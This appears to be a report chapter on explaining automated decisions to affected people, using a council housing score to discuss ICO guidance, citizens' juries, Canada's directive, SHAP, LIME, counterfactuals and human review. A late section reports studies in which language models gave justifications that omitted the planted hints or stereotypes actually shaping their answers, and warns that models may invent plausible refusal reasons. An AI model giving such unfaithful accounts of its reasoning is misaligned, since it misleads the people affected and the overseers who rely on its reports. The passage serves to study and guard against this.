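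In the housing case the factors conflict. The data are social and the applicant may dispute them, which favours explanations of rationale, data and fairness. But the decision is also urgent, and the ICO's advice on urgency favours explanations of impact and of safety and performance. The ICO gives no rule for resolving such conflicts except to consider each case on its merits.

The advice on urgency seems to have been written with patients in mind, and it doesn't suit people who have been refused something. A family due to lose its home on Friday needs to spot any mistake in its records before then, so urgency is a reason to give the rationale and the data sooner. Learning that the council tested its formula carefully doesn't help the family find a mistake.

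The ICO's recruitment example is a system that filters job applications. It learned from past appointments, in which attending an all-male school was associated with reaching a senior post, so it may mark down women. The ICO requires a fairness explanation here, after the rationale and responsibility explanations, and suggests adding data and impact explanations.

For the shopping recommendation, "because you bought a tent" and a contact for questions would cover the basics, which the ICO expects even from low-impact systems. The ICO also warns that the sector can be a misleading guide to impact, because personalised advertising raises a serious question of fairness if advertisements for leadership jobs go mainly to men. A retailer that used the same software to recommend tents and advertise its own vacancies would owe a different explanation for each.

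### The citizens' juries of 2019

Much of this framework comes from two citizens' juries, which the ICO commissioned with a health research centre at the University of Manchester. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question for several days, discuss it and vote. These juries had to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

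The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants, 18 for a jury in Manchester and 18 for one in Coventry. They matched the jurors to the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to the results of a national survey on comfort with automation. Each juror received £500 for the five days, plus £25 in expenses (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

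The jurors first heard neutral talks on the law and on the trade-off. Then one expert argued for accuracy and another for explanations. On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* describes three imaginary systems that the jurors chose between in each scenario. System A was 75% accurate and could explain its reasoning in full. System B was 85% accurate and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. The jurors also rated how important it was for a person to get an explanation.

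| Scenario | Chose A (75%, full explanation) | Chose B (85%, partial) | Chose C (95%, none) | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney scenario, thirteen of the 36 jurors thought an explanation was important, but only three jurors voted for a system that offered one. At least ten of the thirteen therefore chose System C, which offered no explanation.

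In the medical scenarios, jurors said that accuracy saves lives and that donated kidneys are too scarce to waste. They also thought patients couldn't change the factors behind the result, and noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. They wanted job applicants to get feedback that would help them do better next time, and cared less about accuracy there because they doubted that a job had a single best candidate. In the criminal justice scenario, they wanted evidence that the decision was unbiased, and a conversation with the offender about the reasons. Some doubted that any AI could judge whether a person would reoffend, while others hoped that AI would correct police officers' biases.

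HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary from the Manchester health data centre involved, reports that jurors thought speed essential for strokes but not for kidneys. Yet the kidney scenario produced the largest vote for accuracy, so urgency can't be the main reason they favoured accuracy. High impact can't be either, since the criminal justice decision could also change someone's life and jurors voted the other way. Both medical cases use biological data that the person can't change or easily dispute. Four scenarios are too few to settle this, but they support the ICO's data factor better than its urgency factor.

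At the end, no juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context. Most thought an explanation less important where people wouldn't expect one from a human decision-maker, and only one wanted explanations of AI decisions where a human would normally give none. Where humans do give reasons, most jurors wanted similar ones from AI. Nobody asked the jurors about benefits or housing, but their answers suggest that most would have wanted reasons for a housing refusal, which a caseworker would normally have to explain.

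### How much the votes can show

The sample of 36 jurors is small, and its effective size is even smaller because the jurors discussed the scenarios together before voting. In the recruitment scenario, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. The two-vote difference between Systems A and B in the criminal justice scenario is too small to be meaningful. However, System C received 33 votes in the kidney scenario and 8 in the criminal justice scenario, a difference too large to dismiss.

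The choice of witnesses may have widened that gap. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from any offender or rejected applicant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

The wording of the questions may also have mattered. One group of jurors wrote of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is the view of a patient who gets the kidney. The ICO concedes that its scenarios may have encouraged jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. Some industry experts who saw the results asked whether the jurors would have voted the same way if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

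People's answers also depend on whether they are asked to choose between accuracy and explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it. The juries met in February 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since.

### Is the trade-off real?

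The most serious problem is that organisations often don't have to choose between accurate models and understandable ones, as the jurors did. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that accurate models need not be hard to understand. With well-organised data that has meaningful columns, such as criminal records or credit histories, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Rudin therefore wanted organisations to make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

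The ICO knew of this objection when it designed the juries. It used what it calls a "false dichotomy" to find out how much jurors valued explanations, and it admits that this may have led them to trust the accurate system too much. Van der Veer and colleagues also accept that a relatively simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one, in which case there is no trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

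Rudin's argument is weaker for images, where individual pixels mean nothing to a person and deep learning has an advantage. The trade-off between accuracy and explanation is therefore most plausible for a stroke scan and least plausible for job applications and criminal records. Jurors' preferences fit this pattern, since they were willing to give up explanations for the scan but mostly wanted them in the other cases. An organisation that shortlists applicants can often explain its decisions to them without making more mistakes.

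The size of the accuracy gap matters too. In 100 decisions, System A would make 25 mistakes and System C only 5. A juror who chose System C to avoid 20 misdiagnoses might well have preferred the explanation if it meant only one more misdiagnosis, so the medical votes are weak evidence of what jurors would choose if the gap were smaller. The 15 votes for System A in the criminal justice scenario look like stronger evidence, since those jurors accepted 20 more mistakes to get a full explanation. However, some of them may not have believed the accuracy figures. One wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective.

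The jurors also had to treat the accuracy figures as final, although people can use an explanation to get a mistake corrected. System A would need 20 of its 25 mistakes corrected to match System C, which is a lot to expect of the people affected. If the gap were two mistakes, the system with the explanation could easily end up with fewer mistakes after corrections.

In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute held three discussions with data scientists, executives and compliance staff, mostly from private companies. Some of the executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacles were probably cost and staff time. The ICO therefore advises organisations to consider the domain and the likely impact when they choose a model, because it is too late to choose an explainable one after a refused applicant has asked for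 reasons.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's binding *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since April 2019 to systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or related assessments, so it wouldn't cover a shop or most hospitals. Within the federal government, it is broader than the UK and EU rules on solely automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision.

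Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The score places the system on one of four levels, each with its own requirements. Safeguards don't lower the level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so a department must meet the requirements for that level whatever safeguards it promises.

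The Government of Canada last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, after a fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table summarises the wording the government proposed for that amendment in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted text may differ in detail.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
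| Likely effects | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | High, difficult to reverse, possibly ongoing | Very high, irreversible, perpetual |
| Explanation | A general explanation on a public website | The same, plus individual reasons with every refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but staff check its quality and can override it | As level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As level III |
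| Expert review before use | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must tell people in advance that it uses the system. The general explanation must cover the system's role, the data and their sources, how the system evaluates them, the results of any audits, the meaning of the output and the main factors behind a decision. The individual explanation must cover the reason for the decision, the main factors (for instance the scoring or the weights) and how officers used the output.

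The four levels have only two standards of explanation, one for level I and one for levels II to IV. From level II up, each higher level brings more human involvement and scrutiny, but the person affected gets the same explanation. If the council were a federal department, it would have to explain its refusal at either level II or level III, but at level III the computer could not refuse anyone by itself. Level III seems the better fit because losing a home is hard to reverse.

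*A taxonomy for Explainability-by-Design* (2022), which also uses Canada's levels, suggests a more gradual scale, with a public explanation for decisions with no impact, an individual one on request for moderate impact, and an automatic one for high impact. Explaining moderate-impact decisions only on request would save work but, like the right of access in the GDPR, would only help people who know they can ask. The Canadian proposal avoids this problem by requiring reasons with every refusal from level II upwards.

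The scheme depends on departments scoring themselves honestly. They have to publish the assessment, which helps, but a department that wants to automate refusals has a reason to score its system at level II. The 2024 proposal also deleted the section in the 2023 version of the Directive on consequences for departments that fail to comply.

### Can an organisation choose the convenient explanation?

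Advice to consider the context gives organisations a lot of discretion, which they could use in their own interest. Suppose the council writes to the applicant: "We tested our system on 5,000 past applications, and it agreed with our staff in 93% of them. An outside expert found no evidence of bias. Unfortunately, you do not qualify." Those statements could all be true, and they count as "safety and performance" and "fairness" explanations. The council might even say that it chose them because the decision was urgent and had a high impact. But the applicant has learned nothing that would help them contest the refusal.

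The ICO guidance offers some protection against this. It advises organisations to put rationale and responsibility explanations first in most cases, add other types according to context, and document their choices. The council's letter plainly falls short of that advice. However, the ICO also says that organisations may leave the rationale out of the first layer of an explanation, and recommends including it "where practical". A council could follow much of this advice and still keep the reasons where few applicants would find them, and its record of why it did so would help only if somebody read it.

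A better answer is to set a minimum explanation that context can add to but not reduce. The law already sets one for significant decisions that are solely automated. Article 22C, as the ICO reads it, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both require reasons specific to the person. The council's letter gives no such reasons, however good its test results are.

This minimum no longer applies once a caseworker has properly considered the file, and the ICO and Turing guidance is only advice. The objection is therefore strongest for decisions that a person makes with software support. Canada's Directive closes this gap for its federal departments.

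None of the jurors wanted an explanation in every context, and Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a categorical right to one might not serve people's interests and that policymakers should consider different rules for different domains. But the jurors were rejecting explanations that made decisions less accurate, so their answers don't rule out a fixed minimum. Telling a patient what data the system used, who is responsible and how to ask for a review doesn't make the system less accurate, even if it is as opaque as System C. Only giving the rationale may require a different model.

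Canada has a sensible rule for when to explain the rationale for a decision. A department must give reasons whenever it refuses something, and it can't redefine a refusal by appealing to context. A hospital that adopted the same rule would owe reasons to a patient whom the system passed over for a kidney, but not to the patient who received it. The rule is harder to apply to a stroke scan, because a patient whom the system wrongly clears may not realise that they have been refused treatment.

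EDPS (2026), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, similarly combines a minimum with additions in its advice on human oversight. It accepts lighter oversight where the risk is low, but always wants organisations to define the oversight clearly, document it properly and support it with training and technical safeguards.

A fixed minimum stops an organisation from leaving out the reasons, but not from choosing the ones that make it look good. A witness who had worked on Canada's Directive testified that people implementing it had looked for the standard they needed to meet, and that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). If the minimum asks only for the "main factors", the council could truthfully write that rent made up most of the applicant's score and never mention the number of children in its records. The minimum can require all the inputs to a three-input formula, with their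 values and sources, but when a model has several hundred, someone outside the organisation needs to check which ones the organisation chose to report.

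## How should an explanation vary with its audience?

A refused applicant, the caseworker, the appeal tribunal and the scheme's auditor may all ask the council to explain the same score of 32, but they need the answer for different purposes. The applicant has to work out, often within days and without help, whether the refusal was a mistake. The auditor has to find out whether the formula goes wrong across thousands of files, and would learn very little from one letter, however clear.

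### What the affected person has to be able to do

People use explanations of decisions about them in two ways, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls recourse and contestability. Recourse means changing a future decision. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for one and apply again. Contesting means getting a past decision revoked, which requires grounds for saying it was wrong.

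Most of the technical research is about recourse, which suits hiring and lending fairly well but emergency housing badly. The formula gives points for need, so an applicant can gain points only by having another child or by ending up in a worse situation. A refused applicant mainly needs to know whether the council made a mistake. To find out, they need to see which facts the system used, what it did with them and what it left out. They also need to know how to get a mistake corrected. Explanation software concentrates on what the system did with the facts.

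### Feature attribution on the housing score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used tool for feature attribution. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports 193 million downloads of SHAP by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

SHAP takes the difference between a person's output and the average output for a reference group, and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the council's average applicant has 1.5 children and a rent share of 50%, and 30% of applicants have an arrears notice. The average score is then 15 + 25 + 4.5 = 44.5, and the refused applicant is 12.5 points below it. When the formula is a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

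| Input | Average | This applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Rent as a percentage of income | 50 | 44 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Arrears notice | 0.3 | 0 | 15 | −4.5 |

The contributions add up correctly (44.5 − 5 − 3 − 4.5 = 32), but they would be a poor choice for a letter. "Having no arrears notice lowered your score by 4.5 points" would puzzle most people, because the formula never subtracts points. The 4.5 comes only from comparing the applicant with an average one, who has three-tenths of a notice. The plain points (10, 22 and 0) need no such comparison. Attribution is more useful to an analyst who has several hundred inputs and wants to know where to look first.

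SHAP's calculation is more involved when inputs interact. Suppose the 15 points for a notice counted only for families with two or more children. A family with two children, a notice and the same rent share as the applicant would then score 25 points more than the applicant. If an analyst starts from that family's file and first changes the number of children to match the applicant's, all 25 points disappear, and removing the notice afterwards changes nothing. If the analyst removes the notice first, the score falls by 15 points, and changing the number of children then takes away the other 10. SHAP averages over every possible order, which gives 17.5 points to the number of children and 7.5 to the notice. This is a reasonable compromise, borrowed from a game theory method for sharing out a group's winnings, but no single change to the file would move the score by 17.5 points.

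### Why two methods can disagree about one case

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file, runs the system on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. On the council's score it would recover the formula's own weights: 10 per child, 0.5 per percentage point of rent, and 15 for an arrears notice. A chart that ranked the inputs by weight would put the notice first. SHAP, with the average applicant as its reference, puts the number of children first. Rent comes first in the council's own points, which start from zero. So even with a formula this simple, any of the three inputs can come out as the main reason for the refusal.

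All three rankings are calculated correctly. The LIME weights show how far the score would move if an input changed by one unit, the SHAP values show how the applicant differs from the average, and the points show where the 32 came from. A letter is misleading if it lists any of these as "the reasons" without explaining what they measure.

Smaller technical choices also change the explanation. If the council recorded rent as a fraction of income (0.44) instead of a percentage, its weight would be 50 and it would top the LIME chart. Many tools rescale the inputs to avoid this, but someone has to choose the scale. Someone also has to choose how far to alter the copies. Suppose LIME is used to explain the decision rather than the score, and the copies vary only the rent share, between 40% and 48%. Every copy then scores between 30 and 34. The council would refuse them all, so LIME would show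 that rent had no influence.

Most of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had run into such conflicts at work. An organisation can't eliminate the disagreement, but it can choose its method and reference group before it sees individual cases, and record both. If it chooses afterwards, it could do so in a way that deliberately misleads people.

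### Counterfactuals and the missing child

A program that generates counterfactual explanations searches for the version of a person's file that is closest to the real one but gets the opposite result. The council's formula gives three candidates: a rent share of 60%, an arrears notice or a second child. Arithmetic can't determine which is closest, because that depends on whether 16 percentage points of rent count as a bigger change than one notice or one child.

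Programs built for recourse often exclude changes that a person can't reasonably make. This is sensible, since no council should advise anyone to have a child in order to get housing. In this case, though, the filter would leave the applicant with only the suggestions to pay more rent or to fall behind with it, and would remove the one statement that could have exposed the mistake in the file.

Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. A counterfactual mentions only the inputs it changes, so it doesn't reveal wrong values in the others. The more inputs a system has, the more places an error can go unnoticed.

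A plain list of the inputs, with the source of each, has no such gap, and the council can produce that list without explanation software. The longer of its two letters already gave these facts, which would let an applicant with two children get the score corrected to 42.

Proof that an input was wrong is also one of the strongest grounds for overturning a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares the kinds of evidence a person might bring. Suppose LIME showed that a larger rent share lowered an applicant's score. That would look absurd and would suggest that the model was inaccurate somewhere near this applicant's case, but the refusal could still be right. But if the applicant proves that the file is wrong, and the system gives the opposite result on the correct facts, the council can defend the refusal only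 by rejecting its own formula.

People won't check a list of 400 inputs, and they can't check an input that another model calculated, such as "household stability: 0.37". A council whose system uses inputs like these would have to show the raw facts behind each calculated value and list the most influential facts first. Attribution is good for this sorting, even if its numbers never appear in the letter.

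Both papers also suggest letting people test the system themselves a limited number of times, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. The applicant would enter two children and see 42. People might use this to search for the answers that get them accepted. That matters little for the number of children, which the council can verify, but more for anything the council accepts without checking.

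Sometimes the file is correct but the formula leaves out something important. None of the three inputs records, for example, that the applicant's landlord has already changed the locks. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" and argue that people should be able to submit them, especially when the model predicts poorly or the case is uncertain. An explanation helps here only if it shows what the system did not consider. "We looked at three things: children, rent and arrears notices" is enough to show this.

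### Plain language, disability and children

The GDPR requires organisations to give people this information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. In its draft guidance, the ICO discourages overly technical accounts of algorithms or code, and tells organisations to take account of any imbalance of power between them and the people they write to. The council would therefore write "rent as a share of your income" instead of "affordability ratio". It can still give the numbers, since "You scored 32 and needed 40" is plainer than "you did not meet our criteria".

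Asking people which format they like is a poor test of whether they understand it. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people without technical training preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones. The council would do better to give a draft letter to a few past applicants and ask them what they would do next. If someone with two children reads "one child" and doesn't say they would phone the council, the letter needs revising.

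In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities and service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. This includes taking reasonable steps to provide information in an accessible format, and they can't charge the disabled person for doing so. A blind applicant may need a file that works with a screen reader, which a bar chart of SHAP values usually won't. Others may need large print, British Sign Language, a phone call, or an Easy Read version with short sentences and pictures. Each version should keep the inputs, the result and the way to challenge it, since an Easy Read letter that omits the line about the housing records is much less useful.

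The ICO's draft sets extra expectations for explaining decisions to children. Organisations should match the explanation to the child's stage of development, perhaps with pictures or interactive material, and check whether children can understand the decision, the factors behind it and its consequences. Counterfactuals may not work for the youngest children. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently. A 17-year-old parent who applies for housing can understand "with two children, you would have scored 42". For a younger child affected by some other decision, it is better to start with a question such as "We think you go to Hill School. Is that right?"

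### How people respond to explanations

Experiments on explanations mostly measure whether people think a decision is fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation. In the housing case they would look roughly like this:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Your rent added 22 points and your child added 10. |
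| Sensitivity | With a rent share of 60%, we would have accepted your application. |
| Case-based | A past applicant with one child and a rent share of 43% was also unsuccessful. |
| Demographic | We support 35% of applicants in your age group. |

The researchers first interviewed 19 people in a lab about hypothetical adverse decisions involving loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Participants liked sensitivity explanations that offered a realistic alternative. Several objected to any judgment based on what other people had done, and one said a demographic explanation "gives you nothing".

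Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw 12 cases with a single style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how just they found the decisions. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal, and the style made a clear difference. Case-based explanations did worst, particularly compared with sensitivity-based ones. A refused applicant normally gets one letter from one council, which is closer to the first experiment, so an organisation shouldn't expect a change of style to improve its reputation much.

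Participants who said they understood a decision were somewhat more likely to think the person deserved it (a correlation of 0.36), but thinking the process was fair was much more strongly correlated with thinking the outcome was deserved (0.69). These results don't show whether an explanation helped anyone find a mistake. The cases were fictional, nobody stood to lose anything, and the explanations did not come from a real model.

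In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 participants read about Kim, an imaginary customer whose bank had refused a loan for a holiday or a home. The versions differed in whether they included an explanation, whether a human oversaw the automated system, and whether Kim could appeal. Participants then rated the fairness of the information Kim received and of the procedure.

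Explanations made the information seem much fairer, and a right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on either rating. Both ratings predicted how fair people found the whole process, but procedure was the stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.87, compared with 0.27 for information). If that holds outside the experiment, a council would be wrong to put polishing its explanations ahead of making the appeal route easy to find.

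Even with an appeal, people rated Kim's chance to have a say below zero on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated it −1.84 without an appeal, and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation, 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system, while 23 warned that more information could make understanding harder.

Workshops and interviews help to explain the low scores. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a study led by Google researchers, reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants expected AI to apply rigid criteria well and to handle morally complex cases badly. They felt the lack of what the researchers call "negotiability", the chance to go beyond the formal criteria. Yurrita and co-authors interviewed 21 people who had rented out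 their homes, asking them about contesting decisions by public AI systems. The interviewees wanted someone to help them make sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. At the council, a named person who answers the phone would provide much of this.

### What the caseworker needs

If the council uses the score only as a recommendation, the caseworker has to decide whether to follow it for this family. Seeing only "32, refuse" doesn't help them decide. The caseworker needs the same list of inputs as the applicant, with the source and date of each one. If the entry reads "One child, housing records, last updated March 2023", the caseworker can see that it may be out of date and phone to check. The screen should also flag conflicts, for instance when the application form lists a school-age son and the housing records list only a baby.

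Caseworkers also need some information about the system that would clutter a letter: what the formula leaves out, which kinds of household it handles badly, and how often its recommendations are wrong. They can use technical detail that applicants can't, because they see hundreds of cases and can learn what a SHAP chart does and doesn't measure. That doesn't necessarily mean such explanations make their decisions more accurate. The ICO's draft recommends that anyone who reviews an automated decision have the original facts and any new evidence from the affected person.

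### What a tribunal or court needs

A tribunal has to decide whether the council applied lawful rules to the right facts, so it needs evidence that it can test. It needs the inputs as they stood when the decision was made, their sources, the version of the formula then in use, the letter, and a record of any human review. The version matters because the formula can change. If the council raised the rent weight from 0.5 to 0.6 in December and reran a November application for the hearing, it would get 36.4, which is not the figure it based its decision on.

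Explanation software doesn't supply much of this. State and colleagues showed experts in data protection law SHAP charts, counterfactuals from DiCE, and if-then rules from LORE, all explaining a credit model that was right about 81.5% of the time. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The study was small, with nine completed questionnaires and six interviews, and the researchers don't claim that it represents lawyers in general.

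Each expert in the study assessed one customer whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly refused, and their answers differed little between the two. This makes sense because these tools describe how a model reached its prediction, which they can do equally well when the prediction is wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five barriers to challenging an automated decision, and even a perfect explanation would remove only one of them. Besides knowing the reasons, people need access to the evidence, somewhere to take the case, clear standards for judging it, and a remedy if they win. An applicant may fully understand the housing formula and still lose because the council won't release the record that lists one child.

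### What an auditor or regulator needs

Auditors and regulators ask whether the council should be using this formula at all, and whether it works for everyone it affects. Huang and Grote call this "justification", and point out that it shifts the burden of proof from the applicant, who has to find an error to contest a decision, to the organisation, which has to show that its system is reliable. Applicants can't assess the system's reliability themselves, because that takes statistical skill and access to other people's files.

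An auditor therefore needs the code, the test results, the logs and a sample of cases, including accepted ones. With these, the auditor can compare the number of children recorded in each of 200 files with the number the family reports. If the records are wrong for one family in ten, the council has a problem that no individual letter would reveal. The auditor can also check a sample of letters against the logs, which recipients can't do.

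The most important question may be what the formula predicts. It estimates the decisions caseworkers used to make, not who needs housing. Huang and Grote give the similar example of health costs, which may be a poor measure of health needs. A SHAP chart of the council's formula would not reveal this problem, because it shows only how much each input contributed to the score.

An auditor can also test how much the result owes to chance. Analysts make many small choices when they fit a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Freiesleben and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the council's analysts could equally well have chosen any of ten formulas, four of which would lead to the applicant being accepted and six to a refusal. Whatever the right answer is, at least four of the ten are wrong about this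 person. Unless the council has a good reason to prefer the formula it chose, the disagreement is a serious reason to review the case. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to report such figures to the affected person as well. The figures seem unlikely to help someone reading a housing letter, but a tribunal could use them.

### What the public needs

Residents who will never apply for emergency housing still have a say in whether their council should score those who do. They need a system-level explanation that covers the formula, the problem the council wanted to solve, the alternatives it considered, who built the system, what it costs and who bears the consequences of its mistakes. A refused applicant's file would not help them decide, and they have no right to see it.

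Schmude and colleagues tested such an explanation with 43 people, 31 of them in eight focus groups and 12 individually. It explained an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work but never put into live use. Participants could choose from 36 short questions and answers about the algorithm's data, technical details, use and context. They then completed four tasks and decided whether the agency should deploy the algorithm. Two of the focus groups were made up of people such a system would score.

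People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but they missed having someone to talk to. Groups built a shared understanding and used the explanations to find arguments on both sides. A council could apply this result by publishing the questions and answers for people to read at home and then holding a meeting.

### Reasons written by a language model

These explanations take time to write. A language model can produce a fluent letter in seconds, but its fluency is no evidence that the reasons it gives are true. A language model generates text that plausibly continues its input. When someone asks it to justify an answer, it does the same thing, and nothing guarantees that the resulting text describes the computation behind the answer.

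Researchers test this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote justifications that did not mention the pattern. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models justified stereotyped answers without referring to the stereotype.

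Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now out of date and the percentages may not apply to their successors, so an office would need to test the model it uses.

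If a council uses a formula to make the decision and a language model to draft the letter, the model has only the information about the formula that staff give it. A caseworker who pastes in the application and the word "refused" may get back a polite, plausible but invented reason, such as "your rent is affordable for a household of your size". The council can prevent most of these errors by giving the model the recorded inputs, points and threshold, and by using software to compare every figure and factor in the draft with the record. For a formula with three inputs, an ordinary template would be safer and cheaper. A language model is more useful for turning a correct letter into Easy Read or another language, though someone still has to check the result.

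If a caseworker makes a decision and the model writes up the reasons afterwards, the letter may give reasons the caseworker never had. The caseworker should first note the actual reasons, even in a rough sentence or two, and then let the model tidy them up.

Explanation is hardest when the language model itself assesses the application. Its written reasons are an unverified account of its own output, but the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The council can run the same application several times with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name or the order of the documents. If the result changes and the reasons never mention that detail, the reasons are incomplete. Reasons that pass this test may still be incomplete, because the council can only test the influences it thinks of.

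## When does human review count as meaningful in law?

An applicant who notices that a refusal letter leaves out a child still needs someone at the council to correct the record and change the decision. The applicant has a right to demand this review, called human intervention, only if no person was meaningfully involved before the council applied the decision. An organisation that overestimates its staff's involvement can therefore leave the applicant with nobody considering the case before the decision and no procedure for reconsidering it afterwards.

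### Involvement before the decision

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance, lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. They should be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and they should take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

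A reviewer can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a trainee who reads every file but needs a manager's signature to depart from the score lacks authority, while a manager who can overrule any score but sees only the score lacks the data.

The ICO says human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, quotes older ICO guidance that human involvement should usually come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. A reviewer can meet both conditions by acting after the computer produces the score and before the council sends the letter. The analyst who designed the formula and the clerk who typed in the rent acted before there was a result to review, so their involvement doesn't count.

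The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. An HR manager who reviews the data and decides to issue a warning is meaningfully involved. By contrast, a bank makes solely automated decisions if it sets credit limits from customer profiles and has someone look at a case only when the customer challenges it.

The reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a caseworker properly checks one refusal in twenty before it goes out, only that one applicant in twenty has had meaningful human involvement. The checks may still help find faults in the system.

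The ICO also advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved, though it doesn't say what the record should contain. A log showing that a caseworker pressed "Confirm" at 10:42 is weak evidence of meaningful review, and a note that the caseworker phoned the applicant and saw a second child's birth certificate is much better.

The ICO explains that Article 22A draws attention to profiling because profiles are often complex and reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the results. In *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo had already identified automation bias and a lack of interpretability as factors that could make a complex system solely automated despite a reviewer's presence. Interpretability isn't a problem with the housing formula, which has three inputs. With several hundred inputs, a reviewer with full authority to disagree might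 not know when to do so.

### Intervention after the decision

For intervention, the ICO asks for nearly the same qualities in the reviewer: influence, authority, training and attention to the relevant data. The organisation must make sure the review can change the decision, and should again keep a record. The main difference is that the affected person starts the process and can add to the file.

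Spot checks fail here for a different reason. The right belongs to the affected person, who uses it after learning about the decision, and a check the council carries out on its own initiative doesn't respond to anyone's request.

Shoosmiths points out that the legislation doesn't say whether the applicant has a right to a fresh decision by a human, or whether the council can rerun the system after a human has checked the inputs. Either would work for the family whose child was missing from the record, since the formula gives 42 once the record is corrected. Rerunning the formula wouldn't help an applicant whose landlord has changed the locks, because it has no input for that. The ICO's draft favours a right to a fresh decision by a human, since a reviewer who can only rerun the formula has no discretion.

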